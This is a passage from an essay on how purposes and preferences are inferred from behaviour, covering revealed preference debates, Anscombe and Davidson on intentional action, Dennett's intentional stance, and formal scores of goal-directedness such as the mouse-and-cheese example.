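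Dietrich and List defend mentalism by considering how scientists decide what exists. Physicists' standard theory of particles required the Higgs boson long before anyone detected it. They argue that scientists provisionally accept the existence of whatever their best theories require, unless they have independent reasons to doubt those theories. The best theories of economic decisions require something that plays the role of preferences and beliefs. If economics is a normal science, economists should accept that these things are real too.

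A sceptic might grant that preferences are real but deny that they are mental. Dietrich and List reply that playing the right role is at least a good sign that a state is mental. A belief's role is to represent the world to an agent, and a preference's role is to motivate her to act. They leave open whether having a mind takes more than having states that play these roles.

The argument is valid, but how strongly it supports its conclusion depends on how good the theories are. When Davidson and Suppes offered music students bets for classical records, many of the students' preferences were circular. Dietrich and List say that a theory can simplify a mind as a physicist simplifies a planet. Astronomers can observe the planet through a telescope, but economists have mostly inferred preferences from the choices they want to explain. Because several explanations often fit the same choices, Dietrich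 and List urge economists to use other evidence too, including what people say and, occasionally, introspection.

They concede that the dispute sometimes makes little practical difference. If a person's choices involve no uncertainty and meet all the usual conditions, exactly one ranking fits them, and whether that ranking is also in her mind is mostly a metaphysical question. The dispute matters more when several explanations fit. Sen's guest may be following a rule of politeness, trying to win her host's approval, or acting on a taste for apples that depends on how many are left.

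Observing more of her choices would help to separate these explanations. If the host leaves her alone in the kitchen with one apple and she eats it, she probably cared about his approval. But two explanations might both fit every choice she would ever make. Dietrich and List hold that one could still be true and the other false, and that she might be able to say which. An economist who accepts only choices as evidence has to ignore her answer, but a behaviourist like Singer can use it because speaking is also behaviour.

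### Options as the chooser sees them

The philosopher Johanna Thoma gives the most careful reply to Hausman's argument in *In defence of revealed preference theory* (2020). She accepts that nobody can infer preferences from choices without knowing something about beliefs. But she argues that this only requires economists to describe the options as the chooser sees them, which she calls a *limited mentalism*. On this description, Romeo chose death over what he believed was life without Juliet, not over life with her, and it is correct to say that he preferred death to the life he expected.

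Thoma requires the description to fit the person's beliefs about what she can do and what will follow, provided those beliefs are consistent with one another. The description must also include any feature that would change her choice if she believed it present rather than absent. This second condition makes "the last apple" and "an apple when there is another" different options, because the guest treats them differently, so her choices no longer conflict.

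Hausman objects that, on this view, two diners who walk into the same pizzeria make different choices if one of them thinks the other pizzeria is closed, so an observer can't see what people are choosing. He adds that we work out what people believe partly by assuming what they want. Thoma could answer that economists don't have to explain how we find out about beliefs. That is reasonable for an economist who studies well-informed shoppers, but someone else still has to explain it.

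Beck finds a further problem in the second condition. An observer describing the guest's choice includes the number of apples but leaves out, say, the colour of the basket. The obvious reason is that the guest cares about manners and not about the basket's colour. So, Beck argues, Thoma's economist does use information about motives but calls it something else.

The charge is partly right. The observer cannot test every feature of a dinner party, so in practice he will start with the ones he thinks the guest cares about. But in principle he needs no theory of her motives, because he can change the basket, then the number of apples, and see which change affects her choice. A good guess about her motives can help him find a pattern without being part of what he means by "preference".

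Thoma's limited mentalism treats preferences as patterns of choice but beliefs as states of mind, so it cannot define preference by behaviour alone. This is much less than Samuelson wanted in 1938, though it keeps his idea that to prefer something is to choose it.

### One pattern, many mechanisms

In *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, Thoma (2021) also gives a reason to treat preferences as patterns of choice. People choose from habit, on impulse, out of duty or after long thought, and psychologists agree that the way they choose varies with the circumstances. Researchers have also applied decision theory successfully to rats and pigeons. Treating preferences as patterns lets the theory cover all these cases, as long as the choices are consistent, while treating them as a particular state of mind limits it to those who have that state.

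Thoma's main example is a woman who drinks coffee one morning because she likes the taste, and tea the next because she wants to stay calm for an important meeting. To give her a consistent ranking, a decision theorist has to distinguish coffee on a day with a meeting from coffee on a day without one, and may also have to distinguish mornings when she is late or when there is too little coffee left for her flatmate. But on the first morning she probably just fancied coffee. Thoma concludes that people do not have the theory's finely described preferences in mind when they choose, and that their ordinary attitudes explain their choices better.

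Hausman replies that choices are described no more finely than attitudes, since all the woman does is drink coffee one day and tea another. He says a theorist can add the meeting to the description when it matters and ignore the rest. In *Reply to Hausman* (2023), Thoma agrees that such simplifications are often harmless. But she says there is no guarantee that the descriptions that make a person's choices look consistent will also make sense as descriptions of that person's attitudes. She would rather find the pattern in the choices first and then ask what states of mind explain it.

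Beck answers that a mentalist can take the woman's preference to be the whole mechanism that leads her to coffee on quiet days and tea before meetings, whether or not she is conscious of it. Many different mechanisms could produce such a pattern, in a rat as well as in a person, so mentalism can be just as general. Beck adds that mentalism also commits the observer to more. If he has only seen her on quiet days, the claim "she ranks coffee above tea whatever the day" fits every choice he has seen but is false of the mechanism.

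That last point refutes a behaviourist who counts only the choices a person has made, but not Thoma, who also counts the choices a person would make. The woman would choose tea before a meeting, so Thoma can count that choice too. Beck's mentalist and Thoma could agree about everything the woman does or would do, but they would still disagree about whether her preference is one of the causes.

### Whether a pattern can explain a choice

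If preferring coffee is the same thing as choosing it, the preference cannot cause the choice, for the same reason that Brad's jealousy could not cause his jealous behaviour. Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, replies that a good explanation need not give a cause and may instead show that many separate facts belong to one pattern. For example, an economist who explains a hundred of a shopper's purchases with one preference ranking tells us something we could not learn from any single purchase.

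Other defenders have suggested that a pattern of choices can be a cause if changing one choice would change the rest. Beck tests this with a thought experiment. A woman picks coffee over tea. Later she is offered two bets on a coin landing heads, one that wins her coffee and one that wins her tea, and she picks the coffee bet. If somebody had pushed her hand the first time so that she took the tea, she would almost certainly still have bet on coffee. The first choice therefore didn't cause the second, and something else caused both.

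This is a convincing objection to the causal suggestion, but it doesn't answer Vredenburgh's reply. The kind of explanation we need depends on what we want to use it for. Beck borrows an example from Guala in which two neighbours both refuse to give money for a Christmas fair. One hates fairs. The other would like one but expects nobody else to pay, and regrets that it won't take place. Someone who knows about his regret can predict, before the others ever contribute, that he would contribute if they did. A mentalist can easily explain why the regret is evidence for this, whereas a behaviourist can treat it as evidence only after observing that people who express regret tend to behave this way.

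### The objections and relative value

Ackoff measured an outcome's value by how often a system chooses it when it can have any outcome with certainty. Sen's example of the guest shows that this measure depends heavily on how an observer describes the outcomes. Suppose the host lists two outcomes, "she eats an apple" and "she eats nothing". When there is one apple, she eats it on one evening in twenty, so eating an apple has a value of 0.05. When there are two, she eats one on nineteen evenings in twenty, so the value is 0.95.

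Ackoff could explain Ben's changing values by saying that the sourdough had altered the set of outcomes, but that explanation fails here because the second apple adds nothing to the host's list. He could treat the two baskets as different environments, since he defined value for a given environment, but then nothing the host learns from one basket applies to the other. Thoma's better solution is to list "she takes the last apple" and "she takes an apple and leaves one" as different outcomes. Ackoff's rule that outcomes must be exclusive and exhaustive doesn't require this, since the host's original list also satisfies it.

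The argument from belief also applies to Ackoff's definition, because "with certainty" can mean two things. If it means an efficiency of 1, which doesn't depend on what the system believes, then the definition implies that a life with Juliet had no value to Romeo, since he could have had it for certain by waiting and didn't wait. If it means that the system must also be certain, then the definition refers to a belief, and Ackoff has to accept limited mentalism.

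For animals there is a way round this. The keeper can let the goat use both gates until its choices settle, and then swap the food and the water. If the goat soon takes the food gate seven times in ten again, although it is now the other gate, we can reasonably say that it knows where the food is. The keeper has replaced the word "believes" with a procedure. But he can do so only for a choice that recurs, and only with a system that learns. If the goat uses the gates equally often before and after the swap, it may like food and water equally or it may not have noticed which is where. (Whether any amount of behaviour could separate values from beliefs in general is partly a mathematical question.)

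Commitment is less of a problem for Ackoff. He never claimed that what a system values is good for it, so a guest who leaves the apple out of politeness values leaving it, in his sense, even if she goes home hungry. Hausman's voter isn't a counterexample either, because Ackoff's definition is already hypothetical and he can ask which candidate she would pick if she alone could decide the result. Her answer might differ from her vote, since some people would vote for a candidate they would hesitate to install single-handedly. Thoma's point about mechanisms even helps Ackoff, because his definition requires a system to choose its ends but doesn't restrict how.

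Another of Sen's concerns, incomplete preferences, is harder for Ackoff to answer. Hédoin (2016), in *Sen's criticism of revealed preference theory and its 'neo-samuelsonian critique'*, finds that modern revealed preference theory escapes part of Sen's criticism because it does not deny that people have motives. But Hédoin thinks the theory still cannot deal properly with incomplete preferences. Suppose a woman would pick each of two jobs half the time. Each job then has a relative value of 0.5 whether she likes them equally or cannot compare them, so these choices don't distinguish the two cases. An observer could try to tell them apart by adding £100 to one salary. If she liked the jobs equally, she should now take the better-paid one almost every time, but if she couldn't compare them, she may well still pick each about half the time.

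Vredenburgh's defence is also harder for Ackoff to use than for a decision theorist. A probability of choosing food cannot cause the choices that define it, so relative values can help explain those choices only by connecting them with others. Utilities do this through the rule of expected utility, and if its predictions are wrong, we know the utilities have failed. Ackoff has no such rule, and until somebody supplies one, a relative value of 0.7 for food mostly summarises the choices from which the keeper calculated it.

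## Purpose as the agent's reason for acting

Many philosophers of action take a person's purpose to be what she acts for, and think the natural way to find it out is to ask her. A neighbour who has spent a month watching a woman walk to the far shop could ask why she goes that far. If she says "For the rye bread", she tells him what he could only guess from her movements. Taylor had remarked in passing that people need not watch their own behaviour to know what they are after. The British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe built a theory around this kind of knowledge.

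### The man at the pump

Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) connects intentional action with the question "Why?", which people ask in several senses. Speaks's *A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31* (2004) gives an example of each. If somebody says that the cafeteria is serving french fries, we may ask "Why?" to learn her evidence, such as a sign she saw. If the lights go out, we ask for a cause, such as a blown fuse. If a man suddenly walks out of a lecture, we ask for his reason, such as needing more coffee. Anscombe counted an action as intentional if we can ask for the agent's reason in this way, which we can't if he didn't know he was doing it. "For no particular reason" is an acceptable answer, but Anscombe argued that there would be no intentional action if nobody ever gave any other.

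Her best-known example is a man who moves his arm up and down to pump poisoned water. He is pumping the water to fill the tank of a house, and he is filling the tank to poison the people who live there, because he thinks their deaths will bring world peace.

The man is doing only one thing with his body, and most of his answers are further descriptions of it. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* explains that the series of questions reveals an order among these descriptions. He moves his arm in order to pump and pumps in order to fill the tank, so each description gives the means to the next. The later answers go beyond what is happening now. World peace has not come about yet, so it can only be what he intends by pumping. Other true descriptions are not part of this order. If his movements scare a squirrel, he is scaring a squirrel, but not intentionally. Philosophers therefore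 say that an action is intentional *under a description*.

An observer who recorded only outcomes would have trouble telling which of them was the man's purpose. His pumping might fill the tank and scare the squirrel equally reliably, just as a torpedo that closes on a ship also closes on its captain. To help with this, Anscombe proposed that someone who does one thing in order to make another happen can't also accept that the first will prevent the second. If we tell the man that the noise of the pump will warn the family not to drink, and he believes us but carries on pumping, he is not doing it to poison them.

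Anscombe held that a person acting intentionally knows what she is doing *without observation*. She compared this with the way people know the position of their limbs, since nobody works out that her knee is bent from a tingle in it. Speaks contrasts it with a patient who knows that a machine is moving her arm in circles only because she sees it in a mirror. The movement is not her intentional action. The two kinds of knowledge also go wrong differently. If a woman means to buy rye but puts a white loaf in her basket, the mistake is in what she did, whereas if her neighbour then writes down that she bought rye, the mistake is in what he wrote.

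Knowledge of this kind isn't enough to make an action intentional. Speaks points out that a man who falls over because he is dizzy may know that he is falling, and why, without observing himself, though he doesn't fall intentionally. Such knowledge may not even be necessary. The philosopher Donald Davidson imagined a man who presses hard on his pen to make ten carbon copies at once, and has no idea whether he is succeeding. If he is, Davidson thought, he is doing it intentionally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* gives the reply that if the man can make more copies when some come out blank, he may well know that he is making ten, and if he has only one attempt, his success is too lucky to be intentional. This is reasonable, but it doesn't cover John Schwenkler's case of a man who is filling one of several cisterns and knows that some are broken, but not which. His happens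 to be sound, and he seems to be filling it intentionally, although he can say only that he thinks he is.

Self-deception matters more for inferring purposes. In another of Davidson's examples, a man poisons Charles, believing he does it to save Charles pain. He also wants Charles out of the way, and he may be wrong about which motive moved him. An agent's answer is therefore unusually good evidence, but other people can sometimes correct it. If the woman says she walks to the far shop for the bread, but goes only on evenings when a certain assistant is working, her neighbour may understand her purpose better than she does.

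### Having a reason and acting for it

In "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963; reprinted in *Essays on Actions and Events*, 2001), Davidson argued that anyone who acts for a reason has a favourable attitude towards actions of some kind and believes that her action is of that kind. He called this pair a *primary reason*. The woman, for example, wants rye bread and believes that walking to the far shop will get her some. The favourable attitude may be a sense of duty, a settled taste or a passing whim. It need not involve approval, so a person may have a purpose without valuing it. A man may long all his life to drink a can of paint, for instance, without ever thinking it worth doing.

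Like Anscombe, Davidson held that a reason explains an action under some descriptions but not others. A man who flips a switch, turns on the light and illuminates the room may also alert a prowler without knowing it. He has done one thing, which we can describe in four ways. His wish to turn on the light explains why he flipped the switch but not why he alerted the prowler. For a reason to explain an action under a given description, Davidson requires that the agent favour actions with some property F and believe that the action, under that description, has F.

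A person can meet this condition and still act for a different reason. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, Larry goes to Gus the Barber. He wants a haircut and a bottle of cream soda, and he believes he can get both there. Suppose he goes for the haircut. His wish for a soda and his belief that Gus sells it also favour the trip, but they are not why he went. Davidson argued that the reason for which somebody acts is the one that causes the action. Kietzmann (2022), in *Anscombe's and von Wright's non-causalist response to Davidson's challenge*, credits this argument with making the causal view dominant. The challenge for non-causalists is to explain the difference between Larry's two reasons at least as convincingly without appealing to causation.

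Davidson's opponents, such as A. I. Melden, had argued that reasons cannot be causes because a cause must be logically independent of its effect. A driver does not intentionally signal a turn unless he wants or intends to signal, so the wish does not seem logically independent of the action. Davidson answered that the logical connection is between our descriptions of them. For example, we call a burn a sunburn only if the sun caused it, but the sun and the burn are still separate things.

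This answer would not help someone who defines wanting as a tendency to act. Davidson considered defining a man who wants to turn on the light as one who will do whatever he believes will turn it on. The man's want would then explain his flipping the switch only in the rather trivial way that solubility explains why sugar dissolves. Davidson rejected the definition because wants also show in people's feelings and in actions that the wants give them no reason to perform, and because people generally know what they want without evidence. A behaviourist can accommodate some of this, since a sigh at an empty bread shelf is behaviour too, but would find it harder to explain how the woman knows her own wants so reliably without keeping track of her behaviour.

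Guido Löhrer and Scott Sehon (2016) answer Davidson's challenge with the example of Mary, who eats asparagus that is both healthy and delicious. If she would have eaten it even if it had tasted bad, but not if it had been unhealthy, then she ate it for her health. This answer would suit a behaviourist quite well, because Löhrer and Sehon do not base their claims about what Mary would have eaten on causes inside her, and an observer could test those claims by offering her different food.

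### The climber who lets go

Davidson realised that something can cause an action without being the reason for it. In a 1973 essay, he described a climber holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and knows that loosening his hold would achieve this. This wish and belief unnerve him so much that his hands slacken and he loses the rope. They gave him a reason to let go and caused him to do so, but he never chose to let go and did not do it intentionally.

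Davidson concluded that a reason has to cause an action in the right way, but he despaired of spelling out what that way is. Requiring that the wish and belief first make the climber want to loosen his hold doesn't solve the problem, because that want might also cause him to loosen it by unnerving him.

Later philosophers have suggested that an intentional movement must be sensitive to what the agent needs to do. If the rope were sticky, a climber letting go on purpose would adjust how he opened his hands, but the unnerved climber would not. Harry Frankfurt similarly required that something guide the movement as it happens, not just start it. These proposals are surprisingly close to feedback theory, and an experimenter like Powers could test for such control by interfering with the rope. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, philosophers have not agreed on a solution. Sensitivity seems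 a good way to tell an action from a slip, but it does not show what the action is for, since a climber would adjust to a sticky rope whether he was dropping his partner to save himself or to get an inheritance.

### Two men at the same service

Two people can make the same choices for years while acting for different reasons. Davidson mentions a man called James who goes to church to please his mother. Suppose that James and his friend Peter have each gone to the ten o'clock service with their mothers on the last hundred Sundays. Both men like hearing the choir and pleasing their mothers, and both know that going to church lets them do both. But James goes to please his mother, and Peter goes for the singing. An observer with a perfect record of their attendance could not tell which man went for which reason.

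A behaviourist can reply that his definitions also cover what people would do in other conditions. The choir and the mothers have always been there together, so the observer needs to separate them. If each man's own purpose is the only one strong enough to get him out of bed, the men would behave as follows.

| Conditions | James | Peter |
|---|---|---|
| Mother and choir both at ten | Goes at ten | Goes at ten |
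| Mother at ten, choir on holiday | Goes at ten | Stays at home |
| Mother on holiday, choir at ten | Stays at home | Goes at ten |
| Mother at eight, choir at ten | Goes at eight | Goes at ten |

The behavioural reply works well here. The men behave differently as soon as the observer changes either the available ends or the means to them, and the tests don't rely on the men being honest or knowing their own motives. If Peter sincerely said that he went for his mother's sake, his absence whenever the choir was away would be a good reason to doubt him.

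The reply is less successful if each man would go for either reason alone, and if both care more about their mothers than about the choir, so that both would choose the service at eight if they had to decide between them. James and Peter would then make the same choice in every row of the table, but on a given Sunday they might still go for different reasons. Peter might wake up with a hymn in his head and not think of his mother until he sees her in the pew, while James thinks only of his mother. The test that worked for Mary's asparagus fails for Peter, because without the choir he would have remembered his mother and gone for her. The observer's tests show how Peter ranks his ends, but people sometimes act for a lesser end because they aren't thinking of the greater one.

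The behaviourist could look for smaller differences. If a friend had told them on the way that the choir was on holiday, Peter would probably have stopped to think before walking on, while James would have kept going. Their behaviour would have differed even though they made the same choice. A definition of purpose that refers to all behaviour can take the pause into account. Ackoff's definitions refer only to courses of action and outcomes, so he would have to list "goes to church after a pause" as a separate course of action. An observer would be unlikely to think of listing it unless he already suspected what the pause meant.

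We could also imagine that Peter would not pause, and that he and James would behave identically in every possible situation, including how they answered if asked why they had come. A behaviourist would have to say that they had the same purpose that morning. Davidson could say that their purposes differed because different wishes caused them to go. This is an advantage of his account if such a pair is possible, but at least one of the men would have to be lying or wrong about his own reason, and the only evidence of the difference would be inside their heads.

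### Agents who cannot say why

The systems theorists wanted their definitions to cover rats, firms and heating systems, but an account based on reasons fits these much less easily. Davidson held that acting for a reason requires beliefs, that only creatures with the concept of belief can have beliefs, and that animals lack this concept. On this view, a cat creeping up on a bird is not acting intentionally, which is hard to accept. Helen Steward rejects the demand for reasons and argues that a creature can be an agent if it has simpler abilities, such as control over what it does. Others think that some animals meet quite high standards; Kaufmann (2015), for instance, argues that chimpanzees can plan. Anscombe allowed that animals act intentionally even though they cannot express their intentions. This is sensible, but the cat cannot answer "Why?", so an observer who agrees with her must find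 out its purpose in another way, perhaps by moving the bird and watching how the cat responds.

In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, Barandiaran and Rama offer criteria for goal-directed action that don't require the agent to explain itself. An organism has to begin an action in relation to a goal, adjust when something interferes, and end the action in a way that reflects the outcome, for instance by moving on after a success or giving up. They apply these criteria to infants who have repeatedly found a toy in one place and keep reaching there after seeing someone hide it in another. The infants can make a mistake in reaching even though they can't explain what they are reaching for. Barandiaran and Rama base such standards of success on the way living things maintain themselves and their habits, so their account includes babies but probably not heating systems.

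Organisations can answer "Why?", but it is often unclear whose answer counts. Suppose the three directors of a bakery chain vote to close a shop. One wants to save money, another wants to get rid of the manager, and the third wants to turn the building into flats. Each director knows without observation why she voted as she did. Nobody knows in this way why the company closed the shop, so its spokesman has to read the minutes to find out. On Davidson's account, we would look for the attitude and belief that caused the closure, and we would find a different pair in each director. Ackoff's approach is easier to apply because it treats the company as a single chooser. An observer could check whether the company also closes shops that lose money but have popular managers.

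A torpedo cannot answer "Why?", and there is little reason to think it has a favourable attitude towards sinking ships. A philosopher of action might say that the purpose is really the navy's, or that the torpedo has a purpose in a weaker sense that doesn't involve reasons. Accepting the weaker sense means giving up the systems theorists' hope of a single definition of purpose for machines, animals and people.

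## Purpose as the interpretation that best fits behaviour

Interpretationists try to keep a single definition of purpose for machines, animals and people. They hold that a torpedo, a cat or a bakery chain has a purpose if we can predict its behaviour well by treating it as rational, even if it can't explain why it acts. Rosenblueth and colleagues came close to this view in 1943 when they wrote that purposeful behaviour "may be interpreted" as directed to a goal. But we could interpret almost anything that way, so interpretationists need a standard for when such an interpretation is good enough.

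### Dennett's three stances

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett, in *True Believers* (1981), described three strategies for predicting what something will do. When we take the *physical stance*, we rely on physics and on what the thing is made of, as a cook does when she predicts what will happen to a pot left too long on the burner. When we take the *design stance*, we assume that the thing will work as its designer intended, so we can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. When we take the *intentional stance*, we treat the thing as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, and we predict that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants.

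Dennett gives rules for doing this. We start by attributing to the agent all the true beliefs that are relevant to its interests and available from its experience. We also attribute basic desires, such as those for survival, food and comfort, and desires for whatever the agent thinks is the best means of satisfying them. A false belief or a strange desire needs a special explanation. We assume at first that the agent is perfectly rational, then assume less rationality where we have to.

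These rules help the neighbour who wonders whether the woman walks past the near shop because she wrongly thinks it is shut. He should assume that someone who has lived on the street for years knows the opening hours, unless he can explain how she came to be wrong. This is a sensible presumption, but she may still be wrong about the hours.

Dennett holds that a thing really has beliefs and desires if this strategy yields many reliable predictions of its behaviour. He applies the strategy to people, clams, chess computers and thermostats. He even mentions an electrician who protected a water pump from lightning by reasoning that lightning wants to find the best way to the ground.

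*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* proposes a stricter test, the "unity condition". An explanation in terms of wants and beliefs should bring together cases that no single mechanical explanation covers. An animal may dig, climb or chase to get food, and these movements probably share no physiological feature that sets them apart from other movements. A thermostat seems to fail the test because it closes its switch by the same mechanism every time. But an observer has to know something about how the system works inside to apply the test, as with Nagel's account of goal-directedness.

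### Davidson's interpreter

Donald Davidson, who held that reasons cause actions, also had a theory of how we discover people's reasons. He imagined an interpreter who meets a speaker of an unknown language. The interpreter can observe which sentences she accepts and when, but her acceptance depends both on what a sentence means and on what she believes. Suppose she says the same few words whenever she sees a rye loaf. They may mean "that is rye", or "that is white" if she always mistakes rye for white bread. Davidson's interpreter solves this with the *principle of charity*, assuming that she is mostly consistent and mostly right by his own standards. He can then settle on "that is rye" and go on to other sentences.

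Desires add a third unknown. When Davidson and his colleagues measured students' utilities in the 1950s, they assumed that the students understood the bets as the experimenters described them. But a student's choice depends on what he takes the words to mean, as well as on what he believes and wants. Davidson later proposed working out all three together by finding the combination that makes the most sense of everything a person says and does.

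Charity is more important to Davidson than to Dennett. Dennett recommends treating things as rational because it helps us predict them. Davidson thought that a creature we could not interpret as largely rational would have no beliefs or desires. He also denied that animals have beliefs, so his theory cannot cover cats or torpedoes.

### How real the attributed states are

In *Real Patterns* (1991), Dennett explains in what sense he thinks beliefs and desires are real. He printed ten rows of ninety dots, with ten black dots alternating with ten white ones to make five black bars, and then added random errors. Describing the picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. If there are few errors, it is shorter to describe the bars and then list the dots that don't fit. If there are too many, that description is no shorter than the full list of dots. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description is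 shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone has thought of it.

In the same way, the description "she wants rye bread" can replace a long list of movements, and it may be useful even if it is wrong about one walk in ten. Millhouse (2021) finds it unclear how realist this view is. He would instead ask how short a program can be and still interpret the physical system as having the pattern.

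Dennett calls his own view "mild realism" and Davidson's "regular strength realism". The two views differ most clearly on rival interpretations that fit a person's behaviour equally well. Davidson compared these to different utility scales for the same preferences, where nobody needs to ask which scale is correct. Dennett allows for deeper disagreement, in which two interpreters might attribute quite different desires to the same woman and even make different predictions, each dismissing as noise some of what the other explains. If both interpreters did equally well overall, Dennett thinks no further fact would show which desires she really had.

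We may not mind if there is no fact about whether a clam fears danger or just dislikes vibration. It is harder to accept that there is no fact about why a man poisoned Charles, when a court has to decide whether he wanted to spare Charles pain or get him out of the way.

### Agents against devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned Dennett's idea into a calculation. They compared two kinds of description. A *device* responds to its inputs by a rule, while an *agent* does what will best achieve a goal. The observer starts by thinking the two equally likely and then uses Bayes' rule, which gives

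P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d),

where M_g is the probability of the behaviour if the system is an agent and M_d is its probability if the system is a device.

They tried this on a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Described as a device, the triangle chooses each move from a table, based on what is in front of it and which way it last moved. There are about 10^14 such tables. Described as an agent, it is trying to reach one of the balloons. Both descriptions allow some departures from the table or the best route. M_d averages over all possible tables and M_g over all four goals, so a description that could have fitted almost any path gets little credit for fitting this one.

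The table gives minus the natural logarithm of each probability, so a lower number means a better fit.

| Path | As a device | As an agent | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| To a balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Towards one balloon, then to another | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
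| At random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device |

The straight path is over 900 times more probable if the triangle is an agent than if it is not. The third path is nearly twice as long as it needs to be, but it also looks like an agent's because the balloon was hard to reach.

The result for the triangle that changed balloons depends on assuming that the agent can switch goals. When Orseau and colleagues did not allow this, the figure for the agent rose from 30.3 to 92.1, and the device description fit better. An observer who assumed that goals never change would therefore tend to classify Ackoff's purposeful systems, which do change their goals, as devices.

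For the random path, the calculation gives a probability of 0.92 that the triangle is a device. But assigning each of the four moves a probability of one quarter would score 100 × ln 4 = 138.6, which is better than either description. The 0.92 therefore means only that the device description fits less badly than the other one. Similarly, a triangle that turned whenever it met a wall was classified as a device, but the observer had not considered "avoid walls" as a possible goal.

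Orseau and colleagues think Dennett's thermostat is a borderline case, because the descriptions "start heating if it is too cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. They contrast it with part of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game go. This part reacts to each position without searching ahead, but its rule is a huge list of numbers, so describing it as wanting to win is much simpler.

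### A goal for every behaviour

The comparison with devices matters because the agent description rules nothing out by itself. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, showed this by imagining an observer who knows how a system would respond to every possible sequence of inputs, which is more evidence than any real observer could have. The observer looks for a *teleo-environment*, which combines a world the system might believe it is in with an event it might want. The observer may attribute this belief and desire to the system if its behaviour gives the event the best possible chance of happening at least once.

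They proved that every system whose responses involve no randomness is the unique best performer in some teleo-environment. To find one, the observer can imagine a world in which the system can succeed only by doing exactly what it does, and in which any departure ruins its chances for good. A stone that lies still is then the perfect pursuer of a prize that it would lose by moving. Savage's theorem leaves only the zero and the unit of a person's utilities open, but here the rival attributions may have nothing in common. (Proofs in machine learning about inferring rewards concern a narrower problem, in which the observer usually knows the environment.)

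McGregor and colleagues admit that their framework gives no reason to prefer one attribution to another, and that it would rarely be useful to attribute to a real agent the belief that it must do exactly what it does. Orseau and colleagues avoided the problem in their experiments by allowing only four goals. For more general use, they suggested giving less weight to goals that take longer to describe, which would count against a goal that just lists everything a system does.

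However, no goal in this framework makes random behaviour uniquely best, unless something limits what the agent can do, such as a poor memory. For example, a goat might take food seven times in ten and water the other three. As in Savage's theory, a goat that does the best it can will behave this way only if food and water are equally good, and then any other mix would do just as well.

McGregor and colleagues also found that the beliefs an observer attributes can depend on the goal. Suppose a van delivers bread each morning to one of two shops, the near one on nine days in ten and the far one on the rest. A woman needs one loaf. She knows that her husband has already tried the near shop, but she can't reach him and has time to visit only one shop. She should go to the far one, because if the near shop has bread, her husband has already bought some. An observer who assumed that she goes wherever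 she expects to find bread would conclude that she was wrong about the van's deliveries. The framework allows the observer to describe her instead as updating her beliefs on the assumption that she has not yet succeeded, even on days when she probably has.

An observer who can look inside a system may have fewer attributions to choose from. In *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (decision problems in which the agent cannot observe everything that matters), Biehl and Virgo (2022) require the observer to match each internal state with a belief. These beliefs must change according to Bayes' rule when new input arrives, and the system must always take the best action given its belief. The beliefs may be false as long as they are consistent.

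### A score for a mouse

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) score how strongly a system's behaviour points to a particular goal, rather than asking whether the system is an agent. They call the score *maximum entropy goal-directedness*. In their example, a mouse starts in the middle of a grid, with cheese either to its left or right. The mouse knows which side the cheese is on and goes towards it 80 per cent of the time.

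The observer begins by choosing a candidate utility function, such as 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. Next, he looks for the noisy maximiser of this function that best predicts the mouse. A noisy maximiser favours options with higher utility but sometimes picks others. Of all the ways to reach a given average utility, it is the most random, so the observer assumes nothing about the mouse beyond how well it does. Here the noisy maximiser goes towards the cheese with probability

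P(towards) = e^β / (e^β + e^−β),

where β measures how reliably it picks the better option. When β is 0, it moves at random, and when β is large, it nearly always goes to the cheese. The best fit is β = ln 2, which gives 2 / (2 + 0.5) = 0.8.

Finally, the observer compares this prediction with a random guess. On average, the logarithm of the probability that the noisy maximiser gives to the mouse's actual move is

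0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50.

A random guess has a log-probability of ln 0.5 = −0.69. The score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options, and a mouse that ignored the cheese would score 0.

The score measures how much evidence there is for a goal, not how much the mouse wants it. If the observer doubles both utilities, the best-fitting β halves and the score stays at 0.19. A mouse that always ran away from the cheese would also score 0.69, because its behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that a minus sign could mark such cases.

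Reaching an easy goal is weaker evidence of purpose than reaching a hard one. In one experiment, a simulated agent took the best route to a goal region on a small grid with a cliff. Extending the region lowered the agent's score for reaching it, because more routes would have ended there. But the score for the utility function that best fitted the agent's behaviour stayed high. The agent always headed for the nearest squares of the region, so a narrower goal covering only those squares fitted its behaviour well.

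A high score for a result doesn't show whether that result is the system's final goal or a means to it. MacDermott and colleagues proved that if a system can affect its final goal only through some intermediate result, it scores at least as high for that result as for the final goal. Anscombe's man can kill the family only by getting poisoned water into their tank, so he scores at least as high for poisoning the tank as for killing the family. This helps an observer who can't wait for the deaths. But to learn which result was the man's final goal, the observer would have to break the connection between the tank and the family.

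### Whether the score belongs to the system

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, object that these scores measure how well a formal model fits a system rather than a property of the system. They support this by varying the mouse example. If there is no cheese in the grid, a mouse searching for cheese looks the same as one wandering about. If a black hole replaces the cheese and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes, we can't tell from its moves whether it wanted to get there. If two mice compete for the cheese, each one's best move depends on what the other will do, which a model of a single agent leaves out. More complicated models can include both mice, but the calculations soon become too large.

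They also ask what the mouse's goal is. It may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. This is Scheffler's problem of multiple goals again, and an observer can narrow down the possibilities only by changing the situation, for instance by offering the mouse nuts.

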